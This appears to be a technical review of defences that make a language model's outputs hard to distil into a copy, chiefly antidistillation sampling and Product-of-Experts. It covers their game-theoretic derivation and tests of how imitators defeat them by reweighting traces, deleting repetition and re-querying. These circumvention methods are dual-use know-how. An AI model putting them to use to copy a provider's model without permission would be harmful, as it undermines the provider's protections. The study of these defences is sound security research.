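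Small batches limit how far the imitator can reweight traces. Allouah and colleagues loaded six traces at a time. If the program normalizes the weights within each batch, a batch of six broken traces still gets as much total weight as any other, and no batch's weights can diverge from equal weights by more than ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. The researchers also set η to 0.5 directly instead of choosing an adaptation budget and solving for η, so the tests measure the effect of one degree of selectivity, not the most that reweighting could achieve.

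### Antidistillation sampling as a best response

The provider can put the same score into its own formula. The two minus signs cancel, which leaves

$$\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}^{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big\{\lambda\big\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_0),\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}(y\mid x;\theta_0)\big\rangle\Big\}$$

Savani and colleagues arrived at this principle, which underlies ADS, without using a game. The game justifies the exponential form because, if v_grad is the right score and the imitator is passive, no other change of the same average size in nats lowers the value of the release further.

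ADS only approximates this rule. It relies on a proxy and a single small training step, and it works on one token at a time, while the formula applies to whole outputs. The two differ because ADS rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token, whereas the theorem rescales them once for the complete output. The scores don't add to this difference, since a trace's score, like its log-probability, is the sum over its tokens.

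### From a likelihood gap to Product-of-Experts

Allouah and colleagues wanted a score that was cheaper to compute. They chose the gap between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the proxy student give to an output:

$$v_{\mathrm{gap}}(x,y)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}(y\mid x)$$

The gap is large when the teacher finds an output natural and the proxy finds it surprising. Such an output may contain something the proxy has yet to learn. Averaged over the undefended teacher's own answers, the gap is exactly the KL divergence between the teacher and the proxy. Putting it into the provider's response gives

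$$\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}^{\star}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\{-\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}\}\;=\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}^{\,\lambda}$$

The result is a weighted geometric mixture of the two models. Allouah and colleagues call it Product-of-Experts (PoE), after Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 method of combining models by multiplying their probabilities. They write the weight as γ to distinguish it from the strength of ADS. At γ = 0 customers get the teacher's outputs, and at γ = 1 they get those of the proxy, a 3-billion-parameter model in the main experiments.

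Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain the same mixture in another way. Of all distributions q, it is the one that minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{stu}})$$

so it is the closest compromise between the two models. Chan and colleagues used such products for the opposite purpose, to get better answers. On most of their tasks, combining two language models, or one model under two prompts, beat the better of the two. A product does not make text worse in itself. PoE weakens the teacher because its partner knows less.

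PoE and DOGe make opposite assumptions about what a student can learn from. Li and colleagues push the teacher away from the proxy's predictions because they assume unfamiliar text is hard to learn, whereas Allouah and colleagues pull it towards them because they assume unfamiliar text teaches the student most. The gap between the probabilities that the teacher and the proxy assign to a text is arguably a better measure of its value to a student than the proxy's probability alone. Both models assign gibberish a low probability, so its gap can be small, while a correct step that the proxy would have missed has a large gap.

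But a large gap can reflect either the teacher's knowledge or its habits of phrasing. If the proxy rarely writes "Wait, let me double-check", PoE suppresses that phrase as readily as a clever substitution. In the examples that Allouah and colleagues print, the PoE traces mostly keep the logic of the solution and lose the teacher's hesitations and repeated checks, much like the traces from which other researchers deleted such phrases. Losing a clever substitution matters more, because customers pay for a large model to get knowledge that a small one lacks, and the gaps are largest where the output depends on that knowledge.

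### A single token under PoE

Suppose a teacher is solving the problem about the man who drives 37,000 miles every four months and has just restated that fact. Its next word might be "Three", to begin saying that three such periods make a year, or a less specific word such as "First" or "So". The probabilities below are invented. The mixture weight is 0.65, which Allouah and colleagues used for school arithmetic, and the temperature is one.

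| Next token | Teacher | Proxy | Gap (nats) | Teacher^0.35 × proxy^0.65 | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three" | 60% | 10% | 1.79 | 0.187 | 22% |
| "First" | 30% | 50% | −0.51 | 0.418 | 49% |
| "So" | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | 0.246 | 29% |

The products sum to 0.852, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The teacher's most likely option is now the least likely of the three. "First" gains the most because it is plausible under both models.

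This single choice moves the released distribution 0.33 nats from the teacher's. Divergences add up along a trace, so a provider that limits the total to a few nats per answer could make only a dozen or so changes of this size. It has to rely on the two models agreeing about most tokens.

Multiplication also means that a very low probability from the proxy can almost rule out a term the teacher favours. If the teacher gave a technical term a probability of 50 per cent and the proxy gave it one in a million, the weighted product would be about 0.01 per cent, whereas a weighted average would be 17.5 per cent.

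### Why sampling token by token is only approximate

The derivation concerns complete outputs, but a language model has to choose its next token before it knows the rest. To follow the exact rule, the provider would multiply the product for each candidate token v by a further factor:

$$C(v)=\sum_{r}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x,v)^{1-\gamma}\,\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}(r\mid x,v)^{\gamma}$$

where r runs over every possible way to finish the output after v, and x here includes the text so far. C(v) lies between zero and one, and is higher when the two models agree more about what should follow. Nobody can add up all the continuations of a trace that may run to a thousand tokens, so Allouah and colleagues leave the factor out, as most methods of this kind do.

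Omitting C can change the probabilities a great deal. Suppose the teacher and proxy largely agree about what follows "Three" and "First", with C = 0.9 after each, but disagree about what follows "So", with C = 0.3. The exact rule would then give "So" a probability of about 12 per cent instead of 29. Token-by-token sampling favours a word on which both models agree now, even if they disagree about what comes after it.

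Chan and colleagues show this with GPT-2, an early language model. They combined its predictions for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who also wrote books. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy", because both prompts make "a" a likely next word. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". When they prompted GPT-2 directly for a favourite physicist and author, its probabilities correlated at 0.96 with the whole-completion scores and only 0.09 with the token-by-token scores.

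PoE's token rule is still a best response for a provider that looks only one token ahead, because at each position it is the tilt that most reduces the next token's gap for a given number of nats. To get closer to the exact rule, a provider could use sequential Monte Carlo, as Chan and colleagues propose. This method writes several drafts in parallel, compares how well each fits the target distribution, and replaces the less promising drafts with copies of the more promising ones. With enough drafts, the results approach the exact mixture. Chan and colleagues used ten drafts, which would cancel most of the savings PoE is meant to provide.

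PoE saves computation by not calculating how the proxy's weights would change, which means it needs no gradients. For each token, the provider runs the teacher once and the proxy once, and takes a weighted sum of their log-probabilities. ADS needs a gradient only once, at the start, but it runs the proxy twice per token, and in tests it slowed the teacher down considerably more than PoE did.

Unlike ADS, PoE cannot target a particular task, because the likelihood gap does not include a task loss. A provider that wanted to use PoE only for mathematics would have to recognise mathematical prompts and switch the proxy on for those.

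## What the equilibrium implies about preventing imitation

ADS and PoE both come from the rule for a provider facing a passive imitator. Allouah and colleagues also analyse the full game, in which the imitator sees the release and reweights it. They give a formula for the lowest average value to which a provider can limit such an imitator, which helps show whether any protection remains when both sides choose well.

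### A formula for the value of the game

Suppose the provider has already published a release, π_rel. The highest average value that an imitator with ρ nats can get from it is

$$\Psi(\pi_{\mathrm{rel}})=\inf_{\eta>0}\;\frac{\rho+\mathbb E_{x}\big[\ln\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}\big]}{\eta}$$

The proof relies on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Take any reweighting π_eff that the imitator could choose, and measure how far it diverges from the exponential tilt of strength η. For a single prompt, this gives

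$$0\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{rel}})-\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}}[v]+\ln\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}$$

The first term on the right is at most ρ because the imitator must stay within its budget. Moving the average value to the other side and dividing by η shows that the average value is at most the fraction in the formula. Every η gives a valid upper bound, and the lowest bound is exact because the imitator reaches it with the tilt that uses exactly ρ nats. As η goes to zero, the formula covers the passive imitator, who gets the plain average, and as η goes to infinity, it covers an imitator whose budget does not bind, who gets the value of the best output released for each prompt.

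The formula is standard in other fields. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives it for the worst average loss a decision-maker could face if the true probabilities lay within a given KL divergence of an estimate. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) proves it for a developer who wants a language model to do well under the least favourable reweighting of its training text. Both results guard against an unfavourable reweighting that might arise by chance, whereas an imitator chooses it deliberately.

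The provider wants the release with the lowest Ψ. Since Ψ is itself a minimum over η, the provider can minimise over both in either order:

$$\mathcal V(\varepsilon,\rho)=\inf_{\eta>0}\;\inf_{\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}}\;\frac{\rho+\mathbb E_{x}\big[\ln\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}\big]}{\eta}$$

where π_rel has to stay within the fidelity budget ε. This replaces a contest between two opponents with a single minimisation. The provider can try a range of values for η, find the best release for each, and keep the one with the lowest result.

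### Why an equilibrium exists

Allouah and colleagues prove that some release reaches this minimum and that the imitator has a best response to it. They assume finitely many prompts and outputs, which holds for text with a maximum length. The releases within the fidelity budget then form a compact set. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum, so they only have to show that the imitator's best result changes continuously with the release.

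It might seem to jump when the provider removes an output completely. An imitator that could put all its weight on any output with a positive probability would do equally well at one in a million and one in a trillion, and then lose everything at zero. The adaptation budget prevents this. With 0.25 nats, an imitator can raise a one-in-a-million output to about 2.7 per cent of its training data, and a one-in-a-trillion output to about 1.1 per cent. The share falls slowly to zero as the output disappears, so there is no jump. (In the existence proof for altered photographs, a margin for near-best responses served the same purpose.)

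### The equilibrium defence

At equilibrium, the imitator applies an exponential tilt of some strength η*. If η* is finite, Allouah and colleagues show that the provider's release has to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\ln\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta^* v(x,y)}\Big]$$

within the fidelity budget. They do not solve this further, but for one prompt the solution is short. The logarithm rises with the sum inside it, so the provider can minimise the sum. The sum is just the average of e^(η*v) over the released outputs. The provider therefore has the same problem as against a passive imitator, with e^(η*v) in place of v, and the solution has the same form:

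$$\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}^{\star}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big\{-\beta\,e^{\eta^* v(y)}\big\}$$

where β is the strength that uses up the fidelity budget. The simple tilt, e^(−λv), is generally a different defence. It penalises each output in proportion to its value. The equilibrium defence penalises the most valuable outputs far more heavily, because the imitator will give those the most extra weight.

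With several prompts, β differs between them, and the minimisation can have several local solutions. It would then be much harder for a provider to be sure that it had found the best release.

### How an imitator can cancel the simple tilt

Suppose the provider uses the simple tilt with strength λ, and the imitator has the same value function and chooses η = λ. The imitator's training data then follows

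$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}\,e^{\lambda v(x,y)}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

which is exactly the undefended teacher's distribution. Allouah and colleagues do not draw this consequence, but it follows directly from their two best responses. The imitator never needs to see the undefended teacher. In general, a tilt of η applied to the defended outputs has the same result as a tilt of η − λ applied to the originals, so the defence subtracts a fixed amount from the imitator's selectivity.

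Suppose an undefended model answers a prompt with a bare result 50 per cent of the time, an outline 30 per cent of the time and a full solution 20 per cent of the time, and that these answers have values of 0, 1 and 2 to an imitator. A passive imitator then gets an average value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70 per answer.

The provider applies a simple tilt with λ = 1, which multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 0.37 and 0.14 before rescaling them. The tilted distribution diverges from the original by 0.19 nats. A passive imitator's average falls to 0.26, but an imitator with a budget of 0.25 nats can restore the original distribution and bring its average back to 0.70.

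| Release | Bare result | Outline | Full solution | Passive imitator's average | Average with 0.25 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| Simple tilt | 78.4% | 17.3% | 4.2% | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Equilibrium defence | 74.6% | 23.4% | 2.1% | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The defence still helps after the imitator has cancelled it, as the last column shows. Without a defence, the imitator would have used its 0.25-nat budget to favour full solutions and reached 1.27. With the defence, it uses the whole budget to get back to 0.70. To reach 1.27 from the defended outputs, it would need about 1.07 nats, more than four times its budget.

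The formula for Ψ confirms the ceiling of 0.70 for the simple tilt at η = 1. It gives higher ceilings of 0.84 at η = 0.5 and 0.86 at η = 2.

The equilibrium defence also uses 0.19 nats, with η* about 1.13 and β about 0.31. It halves the share of full solutions again and lets more outlines through. This holds the adaptive imitator to 0.67, but gives a passive one slightly more than the simple tilt does. Testing against only a passive imitator would therefore lead to the wrong choice of defence, although the loss in this example would be only 0.03, since nearly all the protection comes from tilting at all.

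### What blocks exact reversal

Reweighting cannot recover an output that the provider never sends. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, state the same condition for importance sampling, which uses weighted draws from one distribution to represent another. In the example, the provider could remove all full solutions using 0.22 nats, only slightly more than the tilt uses. No reweighting could then raise the average above 1, whatever the imitator's budget.

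But an imitator with 0.25 nats would get 0.72 from this release, more than the 0.67 it gets at equilibrium, because bare results and outlines keep their original proportions. So the best defence depends on how selective the provider expects the imitator to be. The game also leaves out the possibility that an imitator uses another model to write the missing solutions. A language model undid Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style changes, and they then suggested tying the corruption more closely to the content of the task, so that a rewriter could not separate the two. That would probably make it harder for readers to separate them too.

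An imitator also needs enough outputs. If it collects N of them and gives them unequal weights, they are worth fewer than N equally weighted ones. Sanz-Alonso and Wang give the approximation

$$N_{\mathrm{effective}}\;\approx\;\frac{N}{\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^2/\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y)}$$

For the simple tilt, the sum is about 1.8, so 10,000 defended answers are about as useful as 5,600 undefended ones. An imitator could compensate by collecting 1.8 times as many answers. To restore the original distribution from the equilibrium release, an imitator would need about 2.6 times as many.

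Long outputs can be much harder to restore. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, accurate reweighting takes roughly e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the available one. Since divergences add up along a trace, 20 independent choices like the one in the example bring D to about 5 nats, and the imitator needs about 150 traces per prompt. With 40 choices, it needs about 22,000. The provider also loses about 4 nats per answer with 20 choices and 8 with 40. An imitator might avoid needing most of these traces by weighting each step separately during training, because it would not have to find a trace in which every choice was good.

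Finally, the imitator has to know the provider's value function. Under PoE, with mixture weight γ, the exact correction is to weight each output in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$$

so the imitator would need the released model's probabilities and the provider's proxy. Many providers no longer show those probabilities. Under ADS, the scores depend heavily on the proxy. When Allouah and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion one from the same family and kept λ the same, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 82 to 21 per cent. An imitator that scored traces with its own model would therefore not know which η cancels the provider's λ.

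This protects the provider less than it seems to, because the imitator wants whatever helps its own student, not an exact reversal. The imitator can measure what helps directly, while the provider has to guess, and a wrong guess can help the imitator. If bare results were really worth 2 and full solutions 0, the simple tilt would raise a passive imitator's average from 1.30 to 1.74. The provider could make such a mistake, since DOGe and PoE make opposite assumptions about whether unfamiliar text teaches a student more or less.

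### When values do not add up

The game scores each output separately and averages the scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write that the assumption behind this, that training examples contribute independently, is "rarely true". Two near-duplicates may each look very useful, but adding both helps little more than adding one. They therefore estimate the change in a model's loss from adding a group of examples as

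$$-\frac1N\sum_i g^{\top}u_i+\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}u_i^{\top}H\,u_j$$

where N is the size of the original training set, g is the gradient of the loss, H measures its curvature, and u_i represents the effect of example i on the model's weights. The first sum treats the examples as independent. The second is larger when examples push the model in similar directions, and it grows with the square of the number of copies. If the first sum credits each copy with a gain of 1 and the second takes back 0.05 for one copy, ten copies bring a gain of 5 instead of 10.

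Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. The estimate tracked the results substantially better than adding up individual scores did. They then used both methods to choose training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, because those examples tended to resemble each other.

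The game therefore probably overstates what an imitator gains by concentrating on its highest-scoring outputs. It also omits the effect of the shared seeds used by Diao and colleagues, which require zero nats and leave 𝒱 unchanged.

### Asking again and training further

The imitator in the game cannot choose its prompts or request more answers. Libon and colleagues found that against the mildest versions of ADS, doubling the number of queries almost restored the student's accuracy. The three-output example suggests why. An imitator that asks four times and keeps the most valuable answer averages 0.78 under the simple tilt, more than the 0.70 it would get by asking the undefended model once.

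However, four questions to the undefended model would have brought the imitator 1.53, and reaching that level under the defence takes about 18 questions. If the imitator can keep asking, the tilt works like multiplying the price of each question by about four and a half. Whether this is enough to deter imitation depends on what the answers cost and what else the imitator could do with the money.

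The game also assumes that the student's training ends with the provider's outputs. In principle, v could measure each output's effect on the final model, after any reinforcement learning, but nobody has estimated it that way. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, students trained on traces of quite different apparent value were sometimes equally good after further training.

### Small changes in nats can be large for readers

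*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a limit in nats, like the fidelity budget, is a poor indicator of how good the answers are. In its example, a reference model gives answers a and b almost half the time each. With a KL limit of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, a developer can move nearly all the probability to either one. If people like a far more than b, two models within the limit can differ exponentially in their usefulness. The developer in the example tries to please people but still ends up with b, because the training method ranks the two answers wrongly. A provider that deliberately avoids certain answers has even less reason to expect the rest to satisfy readers.

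*DistillGuard* argues that distillation copies the same mapping from prompts to responses that customers pay for. If this is right, the values 0, 1 and 2 in the example also measure what a customer gets. A customer who asks once gets the same average as the passive imitator, so the simple tilt cuts it from 0.70 to 0.26, a 63 per cent loss from a change of only 0.19 nats. The adaptive imitator still gets 0.70. To protect itself without harming customers in this way, the provider has to find outputs whose value to customers differs from their value to imitators. The game does not show whether such outputs exist.

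### An equilibrium without protection

An equilibrium exists for every pair of budgets, even when the fidelity budget is zero and the provider cannot defend itself, so the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee protection. Guaranteeing protection would require showing that 𝒱 is low.

The 0.67 in the example is a guarantee of this kind, but only against imitators with at most 0.25 nats. The provider controls its own budget, ε, but cannot enforce ρ. It can only assume a value for ρ, and an imitator that collects more answers can be more selective. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence that overstates its coverage may set back the protection of intellectual property more than no defence would.

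*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing AI models while their owners keep control, shows what stronger statements look like. It proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. It also proves that any scheme meant to resist copying has to keep the number of answers, N, below a cap:

$$N<c\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2}$$

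Here d measures the model's complexity, α is the error tolerance, δ is the permitted chance of failure and c is a constant. A defence must keep the imitator below the cap, but doing so does not prove that the defence works. A provider can count and limit the number of answers, though, which it cannot do with an adaptation budget. The limit has to cover everything the imitator collects, which is difficult when one proxy network can run more than 20,000 accounts at once.

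## How much protection survived in tests

How much an imitator gains by adapting depends on how unevenly a defence damages real text, so the theory does not determine it. Two studies measured this gain in 2026. Allouah and colleagues trained the reweighting imitator from their game on outputs defended by ADS and PoE. Libon and colleagues let an imitator clean up ADS outputs and query the teacher further.

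### Models, problems and training

Allouah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the provider's proxy. The imitator trained a Llama model of the same size as the proxy. The provider therefore prepared for a different family of models from the one it faced, as a real provider probably would.

Allouah and colleagues tested the students on 1,319 GSM8K problems that were not used for training or for the adaptive imitator's scoring. They took 12,500 problems from MATH, using 5,000 for training, 2,500 for scoring and 5,000 for the test. The teacher had 1,024 tokens for each trace and up to 32 more for its answer. They tried nine strengths of each defence on GSM8K and seven on MATH, then picked one strength of each to compare closely, where the two defended teachers were about equally accurate.

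The researchers trained each student for three passes through the traces using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing requirements by keeping a model's original weights fixed and training small additions to them. The passive and adaptive students differed only in how much weight each trace received. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three runs with different random seeds, with standard errors after the ± signs. Generation time is given as a multiple of the undefended teacher's.

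| Problems and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57.2 ± 0.3 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1 | 34.3 ± 0.2 | 51.5 ± 1.5 | 2.93 |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6 | 39.3 ± 3.3 | 49.5 ± 1.2 | 1.64 |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 ± 0.3 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 1.00 |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2 | 9.0 ± 1.3 | 13.5 ± 1.0 | 3.85 |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 12.9 ± 1.1 | 2.33 |

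### What reweighting recovered

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, so less than a quarter of the apparent protection survived. PoE lowered them by 18 and 7 points, so about two fifths survived. ADS looked better than PoE against the passive student and slightly worse against the adaptive one, although that two-point gap is about as large as its standard error.

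This protection also made the provider's answers to customers less accurate. On GSM8K, ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5.1 points and the adaptive student's by 5.2. ADS was designed to hurt students much more than customers, but on these problems the difference almost disappeared. PoE did a little better, lowering the teacher's accuracy by 5.6 points and the student's by 7.3.

The MATH results suggest the same conclusion but are less certain. The teacher lost very little accuracy. The adaptive student scored about two points lower than it did without the defense, but the standard error of that difference is more than one point, and three runs are too few to be confident about it.

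The students also learned so little from MATH traces that there was not much to protect. In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained the same Llama model on only questions and final answers, and it scored 11.25 per cent. Undefended reasoning therefore added only about four points. Passive students trained on defended traces scored below 11.25 per cent, so they would have done better without the reasoning. Adaptive students kept roughly half of the four points under ADS and two fifths under PoE.

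The length limit may have contributed to the low MATH scores. In one printed example, the undefended teacher solves a simple arithmetic problem, checks the result several times and reaches the limit in the middle of a line. Many MATH problems need longer solutions, so the teacher probably reached the limit before finishing some of them.

PoE's clearest advantage was speed. ADS almost tripled the time taken to generate answers on GSM8K and almost quadrupled it on MATH. The proxy in these tests was nearly half the teacher's size, so either defence would probably add proportionally less to the cost of running a very large commercial model.

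### Whether readers could check the reasoning

Allouah and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the traces from 1 to 5, ignoring length and style. A trace earned a 5 if a reader could identify each step, see why it was relevant and check it. PoE produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on both sets of problems and stayed much closer to the undefended teacher.

In one problem, an aeroplane has 12 rows of eight seats, and passengers may use only three quarters of them. The PoE trace finds the 24 empty seats in four numbered steps. The ADS trace opens with "raideight people fit in a row" and then repeats most of the question without calculating anything. Other ADS examples are sound but long-winded. PoE sometimes takes a shorter route than the undefended teacher. Given that f(xy) = f(x)/y and f(30) = 20, the teacher works out a general formula before calculating f(40), while the PoE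 trace rewrites 40 as 30 × 4/3 and divides 20 by 4/3 to get 15.

To check the judge, the researchers collected human ratings of 30 traces, ten from each teacher, without telling the raters which teacher had written each one. The judge's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.40 points on average and were 0.13 points higher overall. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.76. This is good agreement, but obvious failures, such as a page of repeated words, are easy to score as a 1. Thirty traces are not enough to show whether the judge would catch a wrong step in fluent text, which is the kind of fault a customer is most likely to miss.

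### Discarding traces and changing the proxy

In the October 2026 version of their study, Allouah and colleagues tested whether simple filtering could replace reweighting. They discarded whole traces and trained a passive student on the rest. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 32.7 to 35.3 per cent under ADS and from 31.1 to 36.5 per cent under PoE. Reweighting had brought the students to about 50 per cent, so the adaptive imitator was evidently doing more than simple filtering could. The gain under PoE is uncertain because the unfiltered student in this comparison scored eight points below the passive PoE student in the main results, a larger difference than the 5.4 points gained by filtering.

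Switching to a smaller proxy can also make a provider's teacher unusable, as happened with ADS at its old strength. The provider would notice this before release by testing the teacher, but it would have to search for a new strength each time it changed the proxy. It could not tell whether a new proxy was a worse guide to the imitator's student, because it never sees that student.

### What commercial outputs taught the same student

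Allouah and colleagues also trained the Llama student on outputs from three commercial models. On GSM8K, the student scored 0.76 per cent before training, probably because it rarely gave answers in the form the test expected. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to only 3.43 per cent.

| Source of the traces | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
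| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |
| Undefended DeepSeek 7B | 57.24 | 15.17 |

The student learned a lot of arithmetic from all of them. It gained less from summaries than from full traces, but the gains were still substantial. Bare answers were generally less useful. These results support the view that providers already release outputs worth imitating.

But the commercial models were hardly better teachers than a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, and on GSM8K they were slightly worse. The student model had only 3 billion parameters, which probably limited how much it could learn from any teacher. If a leading model and a small one teach equally well, the experiment cannot show whether a defence would protect the abilities that make the leading model better.

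### Three limits on an imitator

Libon and colleagues define an imitator's query budget, Q, as its total number of queries, and its data budget, D, as its number of different prompts. The interface profile, P, covers what the imitator may send, what the provider does to an output before releasing it, and what the imitator receives. For example, two services might run the same defended model, but if one returns whole traces and the other only summaries, the defence could work in one service and fail in the other.

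Earlier tests treated the two budgets as one number, the size of the dataset. Separating them matters because queries cost money and put the imitator's accounts at risk, whereas good prompts take effort to write. If Q is smaller than D, the imitator has to choose which prompts to submit.

To see how much these limits matter, Libon and colleagues tested ADS with the same DeepSeek teacher, Qwen proxy and Llama student. They fixed D at 5,231 GSM8K problems and focused on five ADS strengths that kept the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate.

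### Deleting the repetition

They first kept the original ADS test's limits of one query per prompt and text-only output, and changed only how the imitator processed the text locally. A short program that needed no knowledge of ADS collapsed repeated characters, lines and phrases into single copies. This raised student accuracy well above the published figures at all five ADS strengths.

At the stronger of these settings, ADS had appeared to make the student do worse than if it had never seen the teacher's answers. After the deletions, the student did better than that baseline at every setting. The published protection therefore depended partly on the imitator training on obviously bad answers instead of removing them.

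Hartman and colleagues found enough repetition in ADS traces on MATH to explain this. The longest run of a single token averaged 282 tokens, compared with fewer than two in ordinary traces, and half of the ADS traces ended in a loop. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student on every token in a trace, so a run of 282 identical tokens heavily trains it to repeat itself.

Deleting the repetition keeps correct solutions that filtering discards, which explains the apparent conflict between the deletion result and the small benefit that Allouah and colleagues found from filtering. For example, one trace that Libon and colleagues print contains a correct calculation that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, followed by "xD" repeated to fill the page. An imitator that discards the whole trace loses that calculation. When Libon and colleagues discarded whole traces, in their case those with wrong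 answers, they too found only a marginal gain.

They tried several other ways of cleaning the text:

- A commercial language model, GPT-4o mini, picked out tokens that did not belong. It could delete but not add, so it could not slip in knowledge of its own.
- The student model rewrote the traces itself, after seeing two examples of a messy trace and its clean version.
- A filter removed tokens that the student model found improbable.
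- A program inserted phrases such as "hmm" and "let me think", reversing the defence in which Ding and colleagues had removed them.

The first method, combined with deleting repetition, worked best. The student then lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did, so ADS had the same effect as selling a worse model. Rewriting by the student worked nearly as well at the milder settings. The inserted phrases did little, but they were placed at random, which is a poor test of whether well-placed ones help.

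Removing improbable tokens from the damaged traces left the imitator worse off than leaving them alone. In one example, this cut the subject and verb from "Ralph starts with 175 tennis balls" but kept much of an irrelevant passage about the winter in Wisconsin. Knowing that a defence has damaged a trace is therefore not enough to repair it.

### Asking more questions

When the imitator could make one query per prompt on average, asking again did not help. It could retry problems the teacher had got wrong, but each retry used a query that could have gone to a new problem, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

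Larger query budgets removed this conflict. At the three mildest strengths, an imitator with twice as many queries as prompts almost matched the accuracy of a student trained without ADS, whose teacher sampled at a temperature that gave it the same accuracy as the defended teacher. The strength Allouah and colleagues chose for GSM8K was close to the mildest of these. If the two scales match, doubling the queries would probably have removed much of the protection that reweighting left, but neither group combined the two methods.

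Deterrence seems to require an 11-fold to 19-fold rise in the cost of answers, according to the rough calculation of when copying stops being profitable. Mild ADS raises that cost only about twofold, by doubling the queries a copier needs, and it also slows down every answer the provider sells.

*Caliber* (2026) found a larger increase in the number of queries an imitator needs when the defence adds random noise to an image classifier's scores. When the noise lowered the provider's own accuracy to about 47 per cent, an imitator that sent each picture once got a copy with 44.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.5 per cent with no defence. A usable copy took about four to eight times as many queries, and an almost clean one about 16 times. This imitator had to average out the noise, and averaging 16 answers only cuts it to a quarter, whereas an imitator of a language model can keep asking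 until it gets a good trace.

*Caliber* also tested noise that stays the same whenever someone sends the same picture. Querying the same picture 16 times was then no better than querying it once. A seller of text could return its first answer whenever a prompt is repeated. The imitator might get round this by rewording the prompt, and an honest customer who asked again after a wrong answer would get the same wrong answer.

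### A budget matched to honest use

No particular query budget is obviously the right one for a test. Libon and colleagues' rule that an imitator should get at least as many attempts as an honest customer leads to what they call the matched-utility budget,

$$Q_{\text{matched}}=D\times\mathbb E[N]$$

where N is the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer to a prompt. The average depends on how the errors are distributed. If the teacher solves every problem 70 per cent of the time, a customer needs 1.43 attempts on average. If it solves half of the problems 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, its accuracy is still 70 per cent, but the average rises to 1.56. With 5,231 prompts, the imitator would then get about 8,100 queries.

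At the stronger of the five settings, this budget was enough for almost complete recovery. Strengthening ADS makes customers retry more often, which under this rule also gives the imitator more queries. Libon and colleagues estimated the curve by interpolating from tests at fixed budgets. It is probably a little too low, because they left out problems that the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts, less than a tenth of the total.

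The rule assumes that both parties can recognise a wrong answer. GSM8K comes with an answer key, so the imitator knew which problems to retry. A customer who does not know the answer often cannot tell that they need to ask again. An imitator seeking legal analysis or business advice has the same difficulty, so asking again would probably help it less than it does in arithmetic.

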